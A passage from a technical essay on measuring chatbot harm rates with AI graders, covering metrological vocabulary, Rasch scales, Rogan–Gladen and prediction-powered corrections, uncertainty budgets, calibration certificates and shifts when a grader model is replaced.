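Which harness to use depends on the claim. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same kind of memory. A developer who wants to show that a model *can't* do something dangerous should use whichever harness brings out the most ability, since a user or an attacker may have the same features. A safety case that cited 62.7% as the limit of Astra's skill at these games would have been badly wrong, even if that figure had a small statistical margin of error.

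### Whether "harmful" is a quantity

All of this assumes that there is a quantity to measure. JCGM's vocabulary reserves measurement for quantities, and harmfulness may not be one. The draft fourth edition that JCGM circulated in 2023 sorts properties by the comparisons that make sense for them. One length can be twice another. Two Celsius temperatures have a meaningful difference but not a meaningful ratio. Minerals on the Mohs scale can only be ranked by hardness, but JCGM still counts such ordinal properties as quantities. Two blood groups can only be the same or different, which makes blood group a *nominal property* rather than a quantity.

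A harmful-or-harmless label could reflect an ordered property, like mineral hardness, or an unordered category, like blood group. If the policy ranks answers by severity and forbids everything above a certain point, the label records which side of that cutoff an answer falls on. If the policy is a list of forbidden things, there may be no common scale for a fraudulent letter and advice on self-harm, and the label only puts an answer in a category.

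The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which JCGM published in 2008 and reissued with minor corrections in 2012, has an entry for nominal properties but says little about how to determine them. The draft fourth edition gives them a chapter of twenty entries, mostly adapted from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. It calls assigning a category an "examination" and defines counterparts to calibration and traceability for examinations. The definition of traceability follows the one for measurement results, and the reference may be an authenticated sample or a reference procedure. Examples in the 2023 version include identifying a fish species from its DNA and reading characters on a page with a camera and a neural network. The second example shows that a calibrated system can include software that learned its task.

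The arithmetic of such a chain differs from that of a thermometer's. The 2023 draft describes reliability as the probability that the assigned category matches the reference, and concedes that metrologists have not yet agreed how to treat it. Suppose experts' labels match the policy's intended meaning 98% of the time, and a grader matches the experts 95% of the time. With two categories and independent errors, the grader is right with probability

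$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$$

The second term covers answers where both were wrong and the errors cancelled. The total error rate is 6.8%, close to the sum of 2% and 5%. The rule for combining independent measurement uncertainties would give 5.4%, so each additional link adds more error than it would under that rule.

Metrologists disagree about whether the chapter on nominal properties should exist. JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023) records objections to the 2021 first draft. One commenter wanted to widen the definition of a quantity to include nominal properties and delete the chapter as unnecessary. The working group answered that this would contradict a century of usage. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, thought that nominal properties did not directly belong to metrology and that the chapter was not justified. IUPAC, the international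 chemistry union, wanted some basic terms but objected to inventing others that nobody used.

The 2023 draft extended the definition of metrology to cover examinations. The later draft from ISO/IEC returns to the existing definitions of measurement and metrology and adds notes on nominal properties. Assigning a purely nominal label is therefore not a measurement under either edition.

The fourth edition is still a draft, though its text is close to final. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that the committee agreed in January 2026 to send it to member organisations for a vote, with only editorial changes possible before publication. ISO's voting period closed on 14 July, and the committee next meets in January 2027. The third edition remains the reference until JCGM publishes the new one. The same minutes mention a November 2025 workshop on AI where JCGM's uncertainty group identified uncertainty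 in AI classification as relevant to its work.

The dispute matters less for a harmless rate than for a single label. Determining a donor's blood group is not measurement in JCGM's sense, but a blood bank can count its donors and report what share are group A. That share is a number with an uncertainty, which may come mostly from grouping mistakes. Similarly, an evaluator can report a rate without deciding whether harmfulness has a magnitude, if the categories are clear enough for others to apply.

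### Reading tests as a precedent

Scoring ability involves a bigger claim, because it places systems on a scale. Educational researchers have argued for decades about whether such a scale can be a real measurement. A commenter on the first draft (2021) of the fourth edition of JCGM's vocabulary complained that it overlooked this work, and pointed to a paper by Jackson Stenner, William Fisher and two colleagues on what they call causal Rasch models. The working group considered the subject too advanced for a basic vocabulary and left it to a fifth edition.

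The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed his model in 1960. It gives each reader an ability $\theta$ and each test question a difficulty $b$, and relates them to the probability $P$ of a correct answer:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even. If readers A and B answer the same question, the difference between their log-odds is

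$$(\theta_A - b) - (\theta_B - b) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

The difficulty cancels out, so any suitable question should give the same comparison between the two readers. A test maker can therefore estimate the difficulty of many questions once, give different questions to different pupils, and still report all their results on one scale. This works only if the questions have the same relative difficulty for everybody.

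Fisher and Stenner argue that reading measures built on this model can have metrological traceability. Their main example is the Lexile scale, which comes from a company that Stenner co-founded. Its developers set the scale by placing simple primers at 200 and an encyclopaedia at 1200. An equation predicts the difficulty of any other text from its sentence length and how common its words are. A reader at 1000 should correctly answer about 75% of questions on a text at 1000, which is odds of three to one. Each 250 units of extra difficulty divides the odds by three, so the same reader's expected score on a text at 1250 is 50%.

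The equation is the important part of their case. An ordinary test depends on the pupils who first tried out its questions, much as a new WHO standard depends on the old one. With a theory that predicts difficulty from the text, anyone can write a new test on the same scale, check it against real readers and state its uncertainty. Different publishers can then report results in one unit, and a pupil's result can be traced through the test and the equation to the texts that define the scale.

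Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, objects that this assumes what it should prove. He holds that measuring something means finding its ratio to a unit, which is possible only if the attribute has the right internal structure. Differences in reading ability, for example, would have to add up as lengths do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and he thinks psychologists have mostly built scales without investigating it.

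A good fit to the Rasch model does not settle the matter. If one replaces $\theta$ and $b$ with $A = e^{\theta}$ and $B = e^{b}$, the model becomes

$$P = \frac{A}{A + B}$$

and makes exactly the same predictions. But readers at 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale, who look evenly spaced, are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the second. The data fit both equally well, so they can't show which spacing is the real one.

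Michell also argued that, paradoxically, a more precise test would destroy the information that supposedly makes it a measurement. In the Rasch model, the distances between pupils and questions come entirely from the pattern of inconsistent answers. If pupils made no chance errors, each would answer every question below their ability correctly and fail every question above it, and the results would show only the order of pupils and questions. Defenders reply that the inconsistency is part of how people read, not a fault in the test. They also cite the equation, because text features that predict difficulty so well suggest a real cause behind the scale.

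Michell's objection is convincing about the spacing but weaker against traceability. Rockwell hardness is an ordinal quantity under JCGM's rules, but laboratories calibrate hardness testers with reference blocks and get comparable numbers. Reading measures could work the same way. A school could check whether a pupil had passed a fixed point on the scale, but it could not claim that going from 400 to 500 was as much progress as going from 900 to 1000.

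The requirement that a task be equally difficult for everybody is a more immediate problem for AI. A coding task that one model has memorised is easier for that model than for another of equal skill, so the measured difference between them depends on which tasks the evaluator picks. An AI scale like Lexile would also need an equation that predicts a task's difficulty from its description, but software faults and requests for dangerous advice have no obvious feature that predicts difficulty the way sentence length does for text. A harmless rate needs a set of answers with reference labels and an estimate of how often the grader departs from those labels, but it does not need equal difficulty or such an equation.

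## Calibrating a grader and stating the uncertainty

An evaluator can calibrate a grader much as a laboratory calibrates a thermometer, by running the grader on answers that experts have labelled and counting how often its labels differ from theirs. The evaluator can then use those counts to estimate the rate the experts would have found if they had labelled every answer, and how uncertain that estimate is.

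### Sensitivity and specificity

A yes-or-no grader can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers it doesn't flag. A single figure for overall agreement doesn't show how often the grader makes each kind of error. If 95% of answers are harmless, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, although its sensitivity is zero.

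Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful answers, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The flagged answers are the harmful ones that the grader catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so the flagged rate $p$ is

$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

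Suppose a grader flags 120 of a chatbot's 2,000 answers, or 6%. The evaluators have also run it on 200 answers that experts labelled harmful, of which it flagged 170, and on 400 that they labelled harmless, of which it passed 392. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.85 and its specificity 0.98, and the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.06 + 0.98 - 1}{0.85 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.04}{0.83} \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8%. That is about 96 harmful answers, of which the grader caught 82 and missed 14. It also flagged about 38 of the 1,904 harmless answers. The false alarms outnumber the misses, even though the grader is much better with harmless answers, because there are so many more of them.

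The uncorrected rate is too high here, but it would be too low for a chatbot with a true rate above 11.8%. At that rate, which is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.15), this grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out. The uncorrected rate therefore makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer cut the true rate from 20% to 2%, the uncorrected rate would fall only from 18.6% to 3.7%.

All differences shrink by the same factor, $Se + Sp - 1$, which statisticians call *Youden's J*. It is 0.83 here, compared with 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

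### The uncertainty budget

The corrected rate depends on three proportions, and each comes from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainties by the usual rule for independent errors, after scaling each by its effect on the result:

$$u^2 = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of graded answers, $m_0$ the number of harmless reference items and $m_1$ the number of harmful ones. The example gives this budget:

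| Source of uncertainty | Sample | Standard uncertainty (percentage points) | Share of squared total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 2,000 graded answers | 0.64 | 38% |
| Specificity | 400 harmless reference items | 0.80 | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 200 harmful reference items | 0.15 | 2% |
| Combined | | 1.04 | 100% |

The uncorrected 6% has a standard error of only 0.53 points, about half as much, but that figure ignores the grader's mistakes.

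Specificity contributes the most uncertainty because almost all the answers are harmless. An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the estimated number of false alarms by 19, while the same error in the sensitivity changes the number of harmful answers caught by one. The evaluators also estimated the specificity from only eight mistakes. Doubling the harmless reference items to 800 would reduce the standard error to 0.87 points, compared with 0.93 for doubling the graded answers and 1.03 for doubling the harmful reference items. Even if the grader scored a million answers, the standard error would be 0.82 points.

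Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of reference items between the two classes, using rough error rates from a pilot of about ten items per class. For the 600 items here, the rule gives about 510 harmless and 90 harmful, which would reduce the standard error to 0.98 points.

The simple 95% interval for the corrected rate is 2.8% to 6.9%. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, because a small reference set can easily make a grader look better than it is. Their adjusted interval is 2.5% to 6.8%.

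An evaluator with 600 expert labels might get a more precise estimate without the grader. If the experts labelled 600 of the chatbot's own answers, chosen at random, the resulting rate would have a standard error of about 0.87 points, compared with 1.04 for the corrected grader. The grader is worth using if it scores many more answers, or if the evaluator can reuse the reference set for other systems. Lee and colleagues worked out how good a grader must be to beat human labels alone, assuming it can score unlimited answers. They then tested seven graders on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

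The uncertainty budget covers only the random error from sampling answers and reference items, not the experts' errors or any vagueness in the policy. If vagueness contributes 1.2 points, as in the earlier example of the word "detailed", the total uncertainty rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 points.

It also doesn't show how far to trust any one label. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that neither JCGM's vocabulary nor its standard guide to measurement uncertainty covers uncertainty for nominal properties. They list five sources of uncertainty for a trained classifier: errors in its training data, inputs that don't determine the category, the choice of model, the fitted parameters, and errors in the new input. An evaluator who uses a commercial grader can't examine most of these separately,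 but the grader's error rates on the reference items reflect their combined effect. For single labels, Bilson and colleagues propose reporting a probability for each category, such as a 70% chance that an answer is harmful.

### When failures are rare

The grader in the example would flag about 2% of answers even if none were harmful. If it flagged only 1.5%, the corrected rate would be −0.6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Its grader, used to estimate how often items from different reviewers were similar, had a specificity of 91/94, or 0.968, so the correction was valid only for flagged rates of at least 3.2%.

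The problem becomes severe when there are too few reference items. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a given catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the grader's specificity was estimated from three human-labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The formula also cannot help when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a customer-transaction agent in which people confirmed 23 defects and the grader reported none. With $p = 0$, the corrected rate cannot be above zero, whatever the sensitivity. The study estimated the grader's sensitivity at about 0.2 by counting kinds of defect, but the correction needs the share of individual defective turns that the grader flags.

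Safety tests of leading chatbots often produce very low rates, such as the 1.24% for Claude Opus 4.1. If that were the uncorrected rate from a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85, the true rate would be about 1.5% if the grader's specificity were perfect, but only 0.3% if it were 0.99. A reference set would have to be large enough to distinguish between such specificities. Measuring a specificity of 0.995 with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 5,000 harmless items.

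A safety case usually needs to show that the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the limit is 5%. The chatbot in the example has a corrected rate of 4.8%, but its true rate could easily be above 5%. At a true rate of exactly 5%, the grader would flag 6.15% of answers on average. To keep the chance of wrongly passing such a system to about 5%, the evaluator should require a flagged rate of no more than about 4.7%, by a simple normal approximation. The chatbot fails because its flagged rate is 6%. Unlike this approximation, the test in *Noisy but Valid* guarantees its error rate for finite samples.

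### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can also collect the human labels on a random sample of the answers under test. In *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), the grader scores every answer and experts label the sample. The evaluator then subtracts the grader's average error on the sample from the grader's rate on the remaining answers.

Suppose experts label 600 of the 2,000 answers. In this sample, the grader flags 40 (6.7%) and the experts find 31 harmful (5.2%), so the grader's rate is 1.5 percentage points too high. The grader flags 80 of the other 1,400 answers (5.7%), so the PPI estimate is 5.7 − 1.5 = 4.2%.

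The method corrects only the net error. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports 8 false positives and 16 false negatives for its grader, which partly cancel and lower the rate by only 4 points. A grader can therefore help estimate a rate even if many of its individual labels are wrong.

Plain PPI can give the grader too much weight. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate in the sample, $h$, and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the grader's two rates:

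$$\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the evaluator ignores the grader, and $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI. The evaluator chooses the value that minimises the variance. Here it is about 0.47, and the estimate becomes 4.7%. With the error rates in the example, formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) give these standard errors:

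| Use of 600 expert labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with 400 harmless and 200 harmful reference items | 1.04 |
| Plain PPI | 0.92 |
| Expert labels alone | 0.87 |
| PPI++ | 0.68 |

Plain PPI is slightly worse than doing without the grader, while PPI++ is clearly better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

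$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of labelled answers, $N$ the total, and $\rho^2$ the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the experts'. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.56, so 600 labels are worth about 987. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use.

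### Bias, coverage and sample size in recent studies

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials, a property statisticians call *coverage*. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true rates. Each evaluation used 1,000 graded answers, 200 reference items, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates where the grader's mistakes canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

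Chen and colleagues compared the corrections in simulations of 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled about 20, 100 or 200. All the corrected intervals had roughly the right coverage or more, but their widths differed greatly. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, because the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which was then 0.2. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased.

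They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, judged the same pairs of responses, and each method received a random 10% of the human votes. Over 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of grader and opponent. PPI++ intervals had about the right coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful.

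The result is less favourable to the graders than it looks, because they seem to have added little or nothing to the human votes. The 10% samples contained 41 to 49 of these votes, which alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, no wider than the PPI++ intervals. Both graders were poor at predicting human preferences, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

Researchers often skip the correction when a grader agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated this practice in experiments with no true difference between the two groups. For ratings on a scale, false positives were most common when agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many researchers describe as "almost perfect". This is probably because a grader with little random error makes even a small bias look statistically significant. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk,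 but in one case the false-positive rate was still about 37%, compared with the intended 5%, at a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.81.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and his software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. Thirty labels may be enough to estimate average scores, but they are far too few to estimate rates of rare harm. In the worked example, a random sample of 30 answers would have a 23% chance of containing no harmful answers, and the PPI++ estimate of 4.8% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

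### Calibration curves for scores

Some graders give a score instead of a yes or no, and a *calibration curve* converts it to the score that people would give. Suppose a grader rates answers from 1 to 5, and people have rated some of the same answers:

| Grader's score | Average human score | Share of new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 40% |
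| 5 | 3.9 | 25% |

The grader gives the new answers an average score of 3.7. Replacing each grader score with the average human score for answers at that level lowers the average to 3.1. The grader scores good answers too high and the worst slightly too low, so subtracting the same number from every score would not correct both errors.

The curve's shape also affects precision. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship still gave intervals with correct coverage, because the human-labelled sample corrected the remaining error. A flexible curve, or a separate average for each score as in the table, gave narrower intervals.

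In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) consider calibrating two graders, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with a straight line for each of ten metrics of customer-service calls. They judge the approach reasonable for retail calls, where the graders' scores correlated with human scores at 0.91 and 0.94, and doubtful for telecom calls, where the correlations were 0.30 and 0.59. But these correlations are between average scores across the metrics, so they can't show whether a grader distinguishes good calls from bad ones on any single metric. One metric, the number of turns needed to recover from an error, also has much larger values than the rest. Without it, the retail correlation for GPT-4.1 drops from 0.91 to about 0.70.

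Their figures show which metrics need calibration most. On a measure of whether the agent handled irreversible actions safely, people gave the telecom calls an average of 0.99 and GPT-4.1 gave them 0.20. Three human raters reported averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 recovery turns for one set of telecom calls, so a calibration curve fitted to one rater's counts would be wrong for the other two.

### What every correction assumes

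All these methods assume that the grader errs on new outputs as it did on the reference items, but they differ in which part of its behaviour must stay the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires stable sensitivity and specificity but allows the share of harmful answers to change. PPI requires the average error to stay the same, and a calibration curve requires the average human score for each grader score to stay the same. Both of those averages depend on the mix of answers.

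Suppose the developer improves the chatbot in the worked example until its true rate is 1%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity do not change. The grader now flags 2.8% of answers. An evaluator who reuses the old human labels gets these results:

| Method | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0% |
| PPI, with the old average error | 1.6% |
| Calibration curve, with the old share of flags that were right | 2.7% |

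The last estimate is so high because only 30% of the flags are now right, down from 68%. An evaluator can avoid the problem by having experts label a fresh random sample of the improved chatbot's answers. Because the sample is random, the labelled answers differ from the rest only by chance, but the experts have to repeat the work for every new system.

Reusing one set of Rogan–Gladen error rates is much cheaper, and it can make comparisons more precise. If the same sensitivity and specificity apply to chatbots A and B, the corrected difference is

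$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

When B's corrected rate is subtracted from A's, the specificity's error in the numerator cancels, as a shared certificate error does when two objects are compared on one balance. If the grader flags 6% of A's answers and 5% of B's, the true difference is about 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.87. Treating the two corrected rates as independent would give a standard error of 1.45. But if the grader's specificity is 0.98 for A and 0.97 for B, B's answers get an extra point of false alarms, and the calculated difference is off by about 1.2 points, as much as the difference itself.

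Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested using one set of grader error rates for two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the grader and the shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 13 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

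Mistral Large was much better at grading Qwen (J = 0.38) than Gemma (J = 0.09). Separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ got the direction right and put Gemma 15 points ahead, but its interval of 6 to 24 points also missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking the difference between the estimates before sharing a calibration. That check would have caught the problem in the biology case, but a shared calibration can pass it and still be wrong. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

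### A grader's calibration certificate

A calibration laboratory gives its customer a certificate listing what the laboratory tested, against which reference, and with what uncertainty. A grader's certificate could list the same information. For the worked example, it might read as follows.

| Entry | What it would state |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model version and its settings |
| Prompt | The full grading prompt, and the rule for turning the grader's output into a label |
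| Reference set | 400 harmless and 200 harmful answers, where they came from, who labelled them and how the experts settled disagreements |
| Date | When the grader scored the reference set |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.85 ± 0.025 (170 of 200); specificity 0.98 ± 0.007 (392 of 400); J = 0.83 |
| Valid range | The languages, types of request and systems in the reference set; flagged rates well above 2% |
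| Uncertainty | The formula for a corrected rate, with 1.0 point at a flagged rate of 6% on 2,000 answers |

The ± figures are standard uncertainties. For a score, the certificate would give the calibration curve in place of the two error rates.

Some entries on the certificate matter because a careless procedure can make the grader look better than it is. Arawjo warns against tuning the grading prompt, even informally, on the same items that later measure the grader's errors, since the grader will then do better on those items than on new ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* discloses that its labelling form showed people the grader's verdict, which pulls their answers towards it. The certificate should state that the experts labelled the reference set without seeing the grader's output and that nobody used the set to tune the grading prompt.

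The valid range is the hardest entry to fill in. A thermometer's certificate can give a range of temperatures, but chatbots' styles of answer don't fall on a single scale. The safest course is to list the systems whose answers the evaluators included in the calibration, with separate error rates for each. Fiedler's checklist includes reporting sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and the difference in J when comparing two models.

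A report that relies on the certificate would include the flagged rate, the corrected rate, the correction method, and the sources of uncertainty that its interval covers. A later reader can use the flagged rate to redo the correction if the error rates turn out to be wrong. When the developer replaces the grader, the old certificate no longer applies, but the evaluator can run the new grader on the same reference answers without paying experts to label them again, as long as the existing labels still match the policy.

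## Checking results after a grader is replaced

Evaluators estimated that 4.8% of the example chatbot's answers were harmful, using a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98. Now they move to a newer version of the grader and score the same 2,000 answers again. The new version catches harmful answers just as often, but its specificity is only 0.96, so it flags

$$0.85 \times 0.048 + 0.04 \times 0.952 \approx 0.079$$

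or 7.9% of the answers instead of 6%. Putting 7.9% into the old correction gives a harmful rate of 7.1%. The chatbot appears to have become much worse, though none of its answers has changed.

A change in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the new version's specificity were 0.99, it would raise fewer false alarms than the old correction allows for. A chatbot with a true rate of 6% would then have a corrected rate of 4.9%, just under a limit of 5%.

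Evaluators who know about the replacement can run the new version on the 600 answers that experts have already labelled. It passes 384 of the 400 harmless answers and flags 170 of the 200 harmful ones. With these error rates, the corrected rate is again 4.8%. The standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points because a grader with more false alarms gives a less precise estimate. An *anchor set* is a fixed set of items with frozen labels that evaluators re-score to detect or correct a change in the grader.

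This repair is easy because only one number changed. Four studies from 2026 examined real replacements, which are often more complicated. All four are preprints, and none tested a grader that labels answers harmful or harmless. They are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would go wrong in a safety test.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang studied graders that score research proposals. They used 348 proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers had already scored their soundness and identified flaws. Three pairs of models, each an older and a newer version from the same family, then scored the proposals under the same instructions. The researchers had copies of all six models' weights, so no provider could alter a model during the study. They registered their main tests before collecting the scores.

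They describe a grader as a function that turns a proposal $x$ into a score:

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the grader's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w$ determine how much each criterion counts, $b$ is an offset, and $g$ is an increasing function that converts the total into a score. A new version of the grader can change $w$, $b$ or $g$.

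If only $b$ changes, the *origin* of the scale moves, so the grader becomes stricter or more lenient with every proposal but ranks them as before. If the weights change, some proposals swap places, which is a change of *order*. If $g$ becomes nearly flat, good and bad proposals get almost the same score, and the grader loses *resolution*. A carpenter's tape can have a misplaced zero mark, which shifts its origin, or worn markings, which reduce its resolution, but it has no fault that would reverse the order of two shelves by length.

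The three replacements changed the scores in different ways and by different amounts. Shifts and separation are given below in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put all the proposals in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Replacement | Shift on 48 anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation, old to new | Rank agreement, old with new | Each version with itself |
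|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70 and 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70 and 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34 and 0.76 |

The last column is needed because these graders give somewhat different scores when they score the same proposal twice. Only disagreement beyond that level is due to the replacement. Qwen's ranking changed slightly more than repeat scoring would explain, and Gemma's changed considerably more.

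The two clearest shifts in the table are towards leniency, contrary to the common assumption that newer models are stricter. Gemma's shift on the anchors was misleadingly large, since its shift on the other proposals was too small to distinguish from zero.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set. From the average alone, the new version would have seemed about half a standard deviation more lenient. According to Zhang and Yang, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, and two random selections of that size would differ by 70% on average. But with so many ties, the selection depends heavily on the tie-breaking method, and an appendix to the same paper reports turnover of 34–52% for the three replacements.

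The model still responded to the content of each proposal. It wrote a different justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. The fault was in how it converted its assessments into scores. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning helped only partly. It reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. The same version's scores were not clustered in this way when it graded computer code, so an evaluator who had tested it only on code would have missed the problem.

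### Why recalibration cannot restore the order

The average shift from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was small because larger shifts in opposite directions nearly canceled out. Zhang and Yang divided the proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third, and more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest, so no single offset could correct all three.

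They treat this reversal as the clearest sign that the order changed, but there is a simpler possible explanation. If Gemma 4 merely spread its scores more widely, weak proposals would score lower and strong ones higher without any change in order. The rank agreement in the table is better evidence of reordering. So is the straight line Zhang and Yang fitted from old scores to new ones across the whole pool. A line can correct for a wider spread, yet this one reduced the standard deviation of the individual differences only from 1.33 to 1.29.

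The old score alone isn't enough to correct for a change in the grader's weights. For example, both versions might assess each of two proposals the same way, but the old version counts soundness for 40% and novelty for 60%, while the new one counts them for 80% and 20%.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

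A correction would have to raise A's score from 5.6 to 7.2 and lower B's from 6.4 to 4.8. A *monotone* correction, meaning one that never gives a lower result for a higher score, can't put A above B. A non-monotone correction fails too, because a third proposal rated 6.4 on both criteria would score 6.4 under both versions. The correction would have to turn an old score of 6.4 into 4.8 for B and 6.4 for the third proposal, and the old score alone doesn't distinguish them.

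Zhang and Yang prove the general case. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, $w_{new} = c\,w_{old}$, an exact correction exists:

$$h(s) = g_{new}\Big(c\,\big(g_{old}^{-1}(s) - b_{old}\big) + b_{new}\Big)$$

The correction converts the old score back to the weighted total, then converts that total to the new score. If the two versions' weights are not proportional and the proposals are varied enough, some pairs of proposals must swap places in the ranking, so no monotone correction can work. The proof assumes that both versions assess each criterion identically, which real versions may not do. For Gemma, most of the larger changes in score came with a change in the defects the grader listed.

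Even where a correction is possible, poorly chosen anchors can ruin it. The older Gemma scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, so the researchers had almost no information about the rest of the scale. The line they fitted had a slope of 2.5 and made the average error on other proposals more than 13 times as large. This is like calibrating a thermometer between 6 and 8 °C and then using the correction at 30 °C. For Qwen, a correction fitted to 40 proposals chosen at random from the pool typically removed about three quarters of the average shift, whereas one fitted to the original 24 anchors slightly increased it.

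The new version might also have scored differently because it had more knowledge of the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. But the lists contained little about the proposals' flaws, so better facts might have narrowed the gap more.

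Evaluators who compare only accuracy can also miss reordering. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested graders on four datasets with human judgements, mostly choices between two answers. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 or successive releases of MiniMax. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter one improved accuracy significantly, on two of the datasets. Successive MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

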